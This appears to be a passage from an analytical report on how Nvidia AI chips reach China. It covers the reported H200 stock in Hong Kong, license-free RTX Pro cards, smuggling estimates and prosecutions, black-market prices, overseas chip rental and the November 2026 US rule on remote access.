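But the accounts do not show that the stock exists, because the balance sheet gives a single inventory figure for all products. Inventories also grew only slightly faster than cost of goods sold. Nvidia's report for the previous quarter put inventories at $25.8 billion in April, or 1.26 times that quarter's cost of goods sold. By July the ratio was 1.31. If it had stayed at 1.26, July inventories would have been $1.2 billion lower. About 160,000 to 180,000 H200s could account for that difference, but so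 could any newer product. The comparison would also miss chips that Nvidia had already built by April.

Nvidia does not publish production figures for the H200. Before the first US licenses, unnamed sources said Nvidia would fill initial Chinese orders with 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock, then add production capacity and open orders for it in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February*. Much of a stock of 500,000 may therefore have come from new production. Nvidia could easily have afforded this, since the chips would have cost about 8 percent as much as all the goods it sold in the six months to July. Production on that scale would not stand out in Nvidia's supply commitments, which rose by $111 billion in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That increase is roughly 25 times the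 cost of 600,000 H200s.

A write-down would be a clearer sign of a large stock. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when it lost its Chinese market for the H20. A full write-down of 500,000 H200s would have cut its gross margin for the quarter to October by about 3 percentage points, but the margin barely changed, from 75.0 percent the quarter before to 74.8 percent. This does not rule out a large stock, because Nvidia may expect to sell the chips outside China, where the H200 has many potential buyers.

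Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion, enough to cover the cost of the whole reported stock. But the launch of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems could cause the same drop, so the forecast is weak evidence of a coming write-down.

### Whether the chips could all be in Hong Kong

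If Nvidia owned the chips, that would explain the missing revenue but not why the chips were in Hong Kong. Kessler testified on July 14 that hardly any H200s had gone there. If that was right, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in the next 16 weeks, at more than 5,000 a day. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October averaged about 1,000 a day.

Moving unsold chips to Hong Kong would also have been expensive, because Nvidia would have owed the 25 percent US tariff on the way. For 600,000 chips, the duty would be about $1.2 billion if customs valued them at production cost and about $4 billion at the full selling price. Nvidia had little reason to pay that much to move chips its customers could not import, since it could have kept them in Taiwan until Beijing gave permission.

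US trade statistics are a good way to check whether the whole stock moved legally in those 16 weeks. If it did, US re-exports to Hong Kong should have risen by more than $4 billion a month, or more than $1 billion even if the chips were valued at production cost. An increase that large should be easy to see. Reuters cites no trade figures for the stock.

Hong Kong's own statistics are harder to use because the city imports more than $600 billion of goods a year, many of them electronics on their way to the mainland. A rise in its imports of computer parts without a matching rise in re-exports would be a useful sign of chips in storage, since those chips have been imported but not re-exported.

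### Orders, covert chips or a wrong number

The sources may have confused the number of chips in storage with the number that companies were licensed to buy. Six companies allowed 100,000 chips each could buy 600,000 in total, as could eight companies allowed 75,000 each, and the United States has reportedly used both limits. Such a mistake would explain the low revenue and fit Kessler's testimony. But a figure as round as 600,000 could match these totals by chance, and Reuters described chips in storage, so both of its sources would have had to make the same mistake.

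Chips from outside the licensed program probably make up little of the stock, because a smuggler could earn far more by selling them quickly on the mainland and would have no reason to wait for import permission. One person told Reuters that an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan. That is about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier, while the eight chips inside would cost $216,000 at $27,000 each. The server price is also evidence that mainland buyers had little access to whatever H200s were in Hong Kong.

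The reported figure could also be ten times too high by mistake. A stock of 60,000 would fit within the 40,000 to 90,000 chips that Nvidia had sold but Beijing had apparently not let in. Nothing suggests that the sources made such an error, though, and the Financial Times figure of 500,000 is evidence against it.

The most likely account combines parts of both newspapers' reports. Nvidia had probably built around half a million H200s for China and still owned most of them, directly or on consignment. The number in Hong Kong may have been much smaller, perhaps below 100,000, with the rest in Taiwan or elsewhere. US re-export figures could prove this account wrong.

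### The condition on keeping chips outside the mainland

Beijing's policy gives buyers a reason to store chips in Hong Kong, because regulators want most of each company's US allowance to stay outside the mainland. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, decides on each purchase. If a company buys its full allowance of 100,000 H200s but brings only 10,000 into the mainland, it has to keep the other 90,000 elsewhere. Ten such companies would have to keep 900,000 chips outside the mainland.

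Accounts of the condition differ on whether the companies may use these chips or only store them. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* describes Beijing as wanting the hardware "parked" in Hong Kong, which suggests storage. According to The Standard, regulators told companies they could also use the chips there.

Permission to use H200s in Hong Kong would weaken the policy's protection for Chinese chipmakers, because an engineer in Shenzhen can train a model on them over a network instead of using domestic chips. The condition protects domestic suppliers mainly because Hong Kong has room for few H200s. *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, published in August by the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), reported that the city had too few data centers and that there were concerns about its electricity supply. The article, based on the Financial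 Times, added that sources hoped Beijing would gradually relax the limits. A buyer who shared that hope might store chips in Hong Kong to be ready when it did.

### Whether Hong Kong could power them

An H200 draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts, including its other parts, and cooling and electrical losses might add another 30 percent. These assumptions give the following rough estimates of power demand with every server at full load.

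| H200s in Hong Kong | Eight-chip servers | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000–90,000 (sold but apparently not admitted) | 5,000–11,250 | 65–150 megawatts |
| 600,000 (the reported stock) | 75,000 | 975 megawatts |
| 900,000 (ten companies with 90,000 each) | 112,500 | 1,460 megawatts |

Hong Kong's electricity demand peaks at roughly 10,000 megawatts in summer. Running the reported stock would add about a tenth to that peak, and the servers would need the power day and night. The city could not run the chips soon without new power capacity and many new data centers.

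The Tom's Hardware headline that Hong Kong "can't power" the licensed chips is fair for the full allowances but too strong for the chips Nvidia appears to have sold. Those chips would need 65 to 150 megawatts, about 1 percent of the city's peak demand, so data center space may be the tighter limit. Some buyers could run their chips in Hong Kong while others waited.

### What such a stock would mean for detection

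Six hundred thousand H200s would equal about 4 percent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 12 to 20 times the number that had probably reached the mainland by November. If the chips are in Hong Kong, Beijing could release them to the mainland with one decision. American officials would see no new export, because US rules already treat a chip in Hong Kong as being in China. The licensing, testing and tariff payment would all have taken place already.

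How easily the public could detect the release depends on who owns the chips. If Chinese companies had already bought them, the release would add nothing new to Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia still owned them, it would have to resume the sales it had ended by November 17, and $16 billion of extra revenue would be obvious in its results. But Nvidia publishes its results about three to four weeks after a quarter ends, so investors might not learn of a sale made in the first week of a quarter for nearly four months.

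Sales evidence suggests that the chips easiest to release unnoticed number in the tens of thousands, which is enough for several large training clusters but far fewer than 600,000.

The chips would also take time to put into use. Trucks can cross from Hong Kong to Shenzhen in a few hours, but the buyer then needs servers, network equipment, cooling and electricity. A company with an empty, powered data center might start using 10,000 H200s within weeks. Installing 600,000 would require nearly a gigawatt of capacity and would probably take many months unless the buyers had already prepared the sites.

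Satellite images would help little before the chips were installed, because a warehouse storing them needs neither the cooling equipment nor the large power supply that make a data center recognizable. Hong Kong's monthly re-export figures might show a jump in computer equipment bound for the mainland. The price of H200 servers on the mainland could fall sooner, because buyers who expected hundreds of thousands of chips to arrive would have little reason to keep paying 6 million yuan for a server. More smuggling or better domestic chips could also lower the price, so a sudden fall wouldn't prove that Beijing had opened the border, but it would be a reason to check the trade figures.

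## Nvidia cards that may be sold to China without a license

Nvidia can sell some of its weaker products to most Chinese companies without a US license. It tried this in 2025 with the RTX Pro 6000D, but Beijing told large buyers to cancel their orders. In the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies ordered millions of a similar card, the RTX Pro 5500, but by early December there was no evidence that Nvidia had begun commercial deliveries.

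### How a card stays under the limits

Both products are graphics cards, circuit boards that hold a processor and its memory and plug into a standard computer slot. The published US limit is based on total processing performance (TPP). The lower threshold of 2,400 applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. A card for workstations, which are powerful office computers, needs a license only if its TPP is 4,800 or higher.

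Nvidia must also stay within the bandwidth limits that officials gave chip companies privately in April 2025, including a reported memory limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The RTX Pro 5500's memory bandwidth is just below that, at 1,398 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). If its memory ran as fast as that of the more powerful RTX Pro 6000, its bandwidth would be about 1,460 or 1,570, depending on which of two reported designs is right. Nvidia therefore seems to have slowed the memory to stay under the limit.

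A sale below the limits leaves almost no official record in the United States. Nvidia does not apply for a license, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives no purchase order or list of users. The laboratory test and the 50 percent cap do not apply, nor does the 25 percent tariff, which starts at a TPP of 14,000. The cards can ship directly from an Asian factory to the buyer without a US customs entry or export filing. Nvidia still needs a license to sell to some customers, such as military users and companies on US blacklists.

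### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia built the RTX Pro 6000D for China with a Blackwell-generation processor. According to Briefly's *Beijing demands Chinese tech terminate Nvidia orders*, the card is about as fast as an H20 at high precision but has less than half the memory bandwidth and no fast links to other cards. It is faster than the H20 at 4-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for inference.

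JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce 1.5 million RTX6000D cards in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley predicted a pipeline of 2 million. But demand was tepid when Nvidia began shipping the card in mid-September, according to CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters report. The Express Tribune reported that buyers considered it poor value and that some large companies had ordered none.

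In the same week, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). The newspaper first wrote that the instruction covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The instruction to cancel existing orders went further than the guidance against the H20 a month earlier. Beijing's reported reason was that Chinese chips had become as capable as Nvidia's cut-down products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*.

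The Financial Times also reported that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the cards. That is consistent with weak demand, since even 90,000 cards would have been only 6 percent of JPMorgan's production forecast. So sales were already far below the forecasts before the regulator acted, because of the cards' price and buyers' hope of getting better chips.

Nobody has published how many RTX Pro 6000Ds Nvidia sold. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in that quarter doesn't give a useful estimate, because it also included sales of gaming cards and other products.

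### The orders for the RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 in September 2026 without a press release. By then Chinese companies had less hope of getting better chips, and the price of the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D had doubled in China, according to 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| October 13 | Tansun Technology has agreed to buy 20,000 cards | Stock exchange filing |
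| October 20 | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, and all Chinese customers more than 6 million | Unnamed sources in Reuters |
| November 4 | Nvidia will deliver some tens of thousands over the next few months | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg |
| December 2 | Chinese orders exceed 10 million | The Information |

The October account comes from Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Two people put the orders at 3 million cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, or about $11,400 each. They and a third person said Nvidia had warned that it could not guarantee delivery. One source expected buyers to get 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027.

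These orders are a poor measure of what the companies need. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times as much, and an order that Nvidia cannot fill may cost the buyer little. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) cites The Information for the December total of more than 10 million cards. Those cards would cost about $110 billion and, at 600 watts each, would draw 6 gigawatts before cooling. Chinese demand is clearly strong, but the total is probably higher than what the buyers need.

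### What 3 million cards would add

Nvidia's published specifications for the RTX Pro 5500 omit its speed in AI calculations, but two comparisons give a range. NVIDIA rates the sister card, the RTX Pro 6000, at 4,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, so about 2,000 without it. PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards, lists 24,064 processing cores for that card. The RTX Pro 5500 has 21,760, or 90 percent as many. At the same speed per core it would reach about 1,810 trillion operations, for a TPP of

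1,810 × 4 = 7,240

A card with that score would need a license, so Nvidia must have limited the RTX Pro 5500's AI speed, as it did with the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China with the same number of cores. To stay below 4,800, the RTX Pro 5500 can have at most 30 percent of the arithmetic speed of an H100, which scores 15,832. The lower figure comes from 권, who describes the card's performance as similar to the RTX Pro 6000D's. If the card is only as fast as an H20, it counts as 0.15 of an H100.

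Three million cards would thus add between 450,000 and 910,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 6 percent of the world total in January 2026.

| | RTX Pro 5500 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 300–600 (estimate) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 84 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | about 128 | 900 | 900 |
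| Maximum power (watts) | 600 | 400 | 700 |

The buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Memory bandwidth is a better guide to performance on that work. One card has 29 percent of an H200's bandwidth, so 3 million cards would match about 870,000 H200s by that measure.

### Why the cards are weak for training large models

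Training takes much more memory than inference because the chips must store several numbers for each weight while adjusting it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 16,000 gigabytes. That would fill at least 191 RTX Pro 5500s or 114 H200s, not counting working data.

Developers have to split such a model across many cards, which exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. H200s in the same server do this over dedicated links at 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's current workstation cards lack these links and exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots, at about 128 gigabytes per second. An exchange that takes H200s one second would take these cards about seven seconds, and their processors would be idle for much of that time.

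Nvidia could not fix this by adding fast links, because the reported limit of 1,700 gigabytes per second covers memory and input-output together. That leaves about 300 gigabytes per second for all the card's connections, a third of what the H200 has for its links alone.

Small models avoid much of the problem. If the whole model fits on one card, the cards need to exchange only their adjustments at the end of each step. 정 reports that ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that they could link large numbers of RTX Pro 5500s to put small models through pretraining, the first and most demanding stage of training. The tests weaken the claim that these cards are useful only for inference, but they do not show that a company could train a leading model on the cards.

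### Deliveries and Beijing's attitude

The early tests imply that Chinese companies had obtained at least a few cards by the start of December. According to Stan, Nvidia had told customers to expect samples that month and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. The November Bloomberg report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put deliveries over the following few months at about 1 percent of orders. At $11,000 per card, $70 billion of orders comes to 6.4 million cards, so 1 percent would be 64,000.

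No published account describes an order from Beijing to stop buying the RTX Pro 5500. This is limited evidence of consent, because the regulator did not act against the RTX Pro 6000D until the week shipments began. Officials also want companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, according to AsiaOne, and most of these cards are meant for inference. A proposal in the H200 debate would have capped a company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its purchases of domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*. Beijing could apply the same rule to cards that need no US license.

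Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand. According to 정, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was restricting sales abroad because it struggled to supply customers at home. On November 16, BIS also tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad (Haslam 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). With less computing power for Chinese companies to rent abroad, Beijing may find it harder to reject these cards than it did in 2025.

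### Whether these sales could exceed the licensed ones

Nvidia's licensed H200 sales by October 25, 2026, came to roughly 89,000 to 122,000 chips at $27,000 each, or the same number of H100-equivalents. The table compares possible deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 with that total.

| Cards delivered to China | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of $70 billion in orders | 64,000 | 10,000–19,000 |
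| 5 percent of 6 million | 300,000 | 45,000–91,000 |
| 10 percent of 6 million | 600,000 | 90,000–180,000 |
| Nvidia's maximum world production in 2027 | 3,000,000 | 450,000–910,000 |

Sales of cards that need no license would easily overtake licensed sales in number of chips if Nvidia delivered even 5 percent of the orders. Overtaking them in computing power would take at least 300,000 cards and possibly as many as 800,000, or between a tenth and a quarter of maximum production in 2027. That is plausible, since Chinese customers have ordered more than twice that maximum. Nvidia may choose to make fewer cards, however. Two of Reuters' sources expect it to give much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data center platform. If H200 shipments do not resume, even a modest number of cards would exceed licensed sales in 2027.

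The US limits would still make this computing power expensive. At $11,400 per card, one H100-equivalent costs $38,000 to $76,000, compared with $27,000 for an H200, and uses about three to six times as much electricity. A critic of the limits could argue that companies willing to pay this much will get the computing power anyway, without the safeguards attached to the H200.

### Which disclosures would show the cards

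The cards would be harder to count than licensed H200s, because no government agency has a record of each sale. Outsiders got their first H200 figures from leaks about licenses and testimony from BIS officials, but these sources would help little with cards that need no license. Company accounts could still reveal large sales.

Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters in China is the most useful figure. If Nvidia delivered 300,000 cards in one quarter, it would bring in $3.4 billion, more than all its Chinese revenue in the quarter to October 2025. An analyst could subtract any licensed sales that Nvidia announces and look for a jump in the remaining revenue, although sales of gaming cards and networking equipment would make the result less precise.

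Nvidia's reported revenue may offer a second clue, depending on how the company classifies the cards. In the quarter to October 2026, it had $8.2 billion in revenue outside its data center business. An extra $3.4 billion would raise that by about 40 percent, but would hardly show in data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Nvidia has a reason to report the cards outside the data center business, because they avoid the stricter threshold only if they are not marketed for data centers. If it does, its forecast of no data center computing revenue from China would not rule out large sales of the cards.

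Chinese buyers' filings can include the number of cards ordered. Tansun, which is listed in Shenzhen, disclosed its order a week before the Reuters report and warned that shortages and foreign technology controls could delay or reduce delivery. But its 20,000 cards are 0.3 percent of the 6 million that Chinese customers had reportedly ordered. ByteDance is privately owned and publishes no such filings, while Alibaba and Tencent report capital spending as totals that do not identify the chips. Commercial deliveries that begin in February or March 2027 would first appear in Nvidia's results around May.

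## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also get Nvidia computing power outside licensed sales. Smugglers bring chips into China in breach of US export controls, and data centers abroad rent chips to Chinese customers, who use them over a network. The newest central estimate is that chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly three times that of all the H20s Nvidia shipped before the April 2025 ban. Rentals are harder to estimate, but a single project reported for ByteDance in Malaysia would match Nvidia's best quarter of licensed H200 sales.

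### Counting the sellers

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025).

The method is to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses the CNAS inputs, which are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which give 117,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. This estimate can hardly be precise, because nobody knows how many chips a typical seller moves. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

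CNAS also looked at sellers' advertisements. Among those that stated stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400. That implied roughly 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same chips, and a dealer may advertise chips before he has them.

### Counting the alleged cases

Epoch AI's estimate is the newest. It combines the count of sellers with a second method, which starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains:

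smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that is detected

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up almost 90 percent of that total. The indictment of employees of the American server maker Supermicro accounts for 141,000, and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for 111,000.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and the midpoint, three quarters, is 106,000. Adding half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest brings the sum to about 191,000. Epoch AI's typical 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting reduces this to 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a 90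 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The simplified version gives 190,000 at a rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent, nearly the same range as the full simulation. Epoch AI chose its central rate of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The analogy is reasonable because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments, but no evidence from chip smuggling itself confirms it.

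Epoch AI gets a higher estimate by counting sellers: 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It assumes there were 20 to 200 sellers in 2025 and allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find.

Averaging the two results gives the final estimate of 660,000 and narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This interval is somewhat too narrow because both methods rely on some of the same newspaper investigations and may describe some of the same chips, so an error in one could also affect the other.

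The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the main estimates. The ChinaTalk figures come from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at that newsletter, who extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
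| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in the speed of the chips than in their number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, mostly the B200, which it counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk assumes that more were H100s.

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, about eight times the H20s that Nvidia sold to China that year. The low end of its interval, 189,000, is still more than three times those sales. None of these estimates covers 2026.

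### A gap in the trade statistics

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on informants. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026), China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The report says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a gap of $3.2 billion would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The figure would be 90,000 to 120,000 if the Chinese import values included a smuggler's markup of 50 to 100 percent. Either amount would fit easily within the total estimate.

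Such a gap can also have innocent causes. China normally records imports by the country where the goods were made, so if a server is built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China could record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. The method is still promising because it can detect chips that evaded American controls but went through Chinese customs openly. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than the exporter does.

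### How late the prosecutions came

Three American cases give both the dates of the shipments and the date on which the public learned of them.

| Case | Alleged volume | Shipments | Case made public | Delay from first to last shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 20, 2025 | 13 to 10 months |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 8, 2025 | 14 to 7 months |
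| Supermicro employees, New York | $510 million of servers, out of $2.5 billion sold to the same buyer | April to May 2025 | March 2026 | 11 to 10 months |

The Janford case was small. It involved 400 A100s, a chip from 2020, which Epoch AI counts as only 126 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants used a company with a real estate name as a front and gave false information about the chips' destination.

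Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the court kept the case sealed for another two months. The Justice Department announced the case on the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea agreement.

The Supermicro case is much larger. Prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment gives dates for only $510 million of those servers. At the average value per chip across the full $2.5 billion, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, in a few weeks. The H20s that Nvidia sold under its August 2025 licenses amounted to about 750 H100-equivalents. If the full $2.5 billion went to China, this one scheme delivered more computing power than all of Nvidia's licensed H200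 sales. Epoch AI's low estimate is half that amount, and the defendants have not been convicted.

The government knew before the public did. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to the Supermicro buyer and the indictment. A delay of 7 to 14 months therefore partly reflects the time it takes to prepare a case in secret. That figure also covers only the schemes that investigators caught, since the others have not yet become public.

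The evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is weaker than in cases that led to indictments. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, but some could also have been in storage or in transit. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026), the New York Times first made a federal inquiry public in October 2025, more than two years after the company took its present name. Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were smuggled.

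### What street prices reveal

Unofficial prices appear much sooner than court cases. By October 2026 the price of an H200 server on the mainland had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. Most of the other published quotes are for servers with eight B300s, a faster Blackwell chip.

| Date | Price of a Blackwell server in China | Reported by |
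|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $0.6 million) | TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) |
| April 2026 | Almost $1 million | 凤凰网's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | 凤凰网 |
| October 2026 | More than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) | Quotes from sellers |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* |

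A price can rise because fewer chips are coming in or because buyers want more of them. If the police break up a large smuggling ring and demand stays the same, the price rises but fewer chips are smuggled. The price also rises if demand doubles and smugglers respond by bringing in more chips. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened from a quoted price alone, and nobody has published the number of servers sold at these prices.

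The press has offered both explanations for the rise in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网 attributed it mainly to American action against the smuggling routes, while TechNews, summarizing the Financial Times, stressed that Chinese demand had remained strong. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) also cited a freeze at Chinese customs, and reported that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Buyers were also converting gaming cards. Such high prices for old hardware suggest a real shortage of better chips, but a surge in demand would have the same effect.

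A worldwide rise in the price of AI hardware can explain perhaps a third, at most, of the increase in the Chinese price of a B300 server. In June the server cost about $400,000 in the United States. Ferreira's markup of five to six times implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000 in November, which is 40 to 70 percent higher. Had the Chinese price risen at the same rate, it would have reached $1.6 million to $1.9 million instead of $3.4 million. The rest of the increase has causes specific to China, such as tighter enforcement, Beijing's import limits or faster growth in Chinese demand.

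These are asking prices in a small market, where a seller with a single server can ask for almost anything, and the November figure is the highest one quoted. The evidence supports the direction of the change well, but not the exact multiple.

A crackdown that raises prices also strengthens the motive to start a new smuggling operation. When a server sells for $2.7 million more than it costs in the United States, smugglers can lose many shipments to seizure and still make money.

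### Why renting abroad was legal

Export controls traditionally cover things that move, such as a chip, a copy of a program or a technical drawing. A company in Beijing that sends data to a computer in Malaysia and gets results back never receives the chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity in this way was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014.

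That interpretation made little difference when customers mostly rented ordinary servers, but it mattered much more after 2022 because Chinese developers could now rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and ByteDance both trained models abroad on leased hardware, which was legal as long as a compliant foreign company owned and managed it.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, explained that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in Singapore or Malaysia. The requirement dated from November 2023, though some coverage presented it as new. A ByteDance subsidiary therefore could not buy B200s for use in Malaysia without a license, but ByteDance could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

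### How much Chinese companies rent

In the best-documented project, ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200s, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, this would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia probably sold nearly the same number of H200s, 89,000, to China under license in the quarter to October 2026.

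This was still a plan, and Aolani would have had to grow about 25-fold to carry it out, because it had only about $100 million of hardware at the time. ByteDance also intended to use some of the capacity to serve its hundreds of millions of users outside China.

The total amount that Chinese customers rent is much less certain. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide could rent about 9 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. That estimate covers the whole market and gives little indication of Chinese customers' share. A 5 percent share would be 450,000 H100-equivalents, and a 10 percent share would be 900,000, which is more than the central estimate for smuggling.

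ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China, including smuggled chips, domestic chips and an estimate for Western cloud services. A second calculation, based on what Chinese AI services need, came to 2.8 million. The agreement is weak support because the author already knew the first figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for the scale of remote access when it decided to restrict it.

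### The rule of November 16, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended much of this freedom. BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Its main provision requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

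The rule sets the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up over all the chips involved. For the H200 this gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

or about 95 eight-chip servers. About 300 B200s would reach the same total. The planned ByteDance site in Malaysia would exceed it roughly 120 times. A Chinese startup renting a few dozen servers would stay below it, as long as the data center's other Chinese business did not push the total over the line.

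The threshold also applies to linked data centers, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips for European customers would need a license to rent them to Alibaba later.

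Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for companies that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for those content with what they have. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

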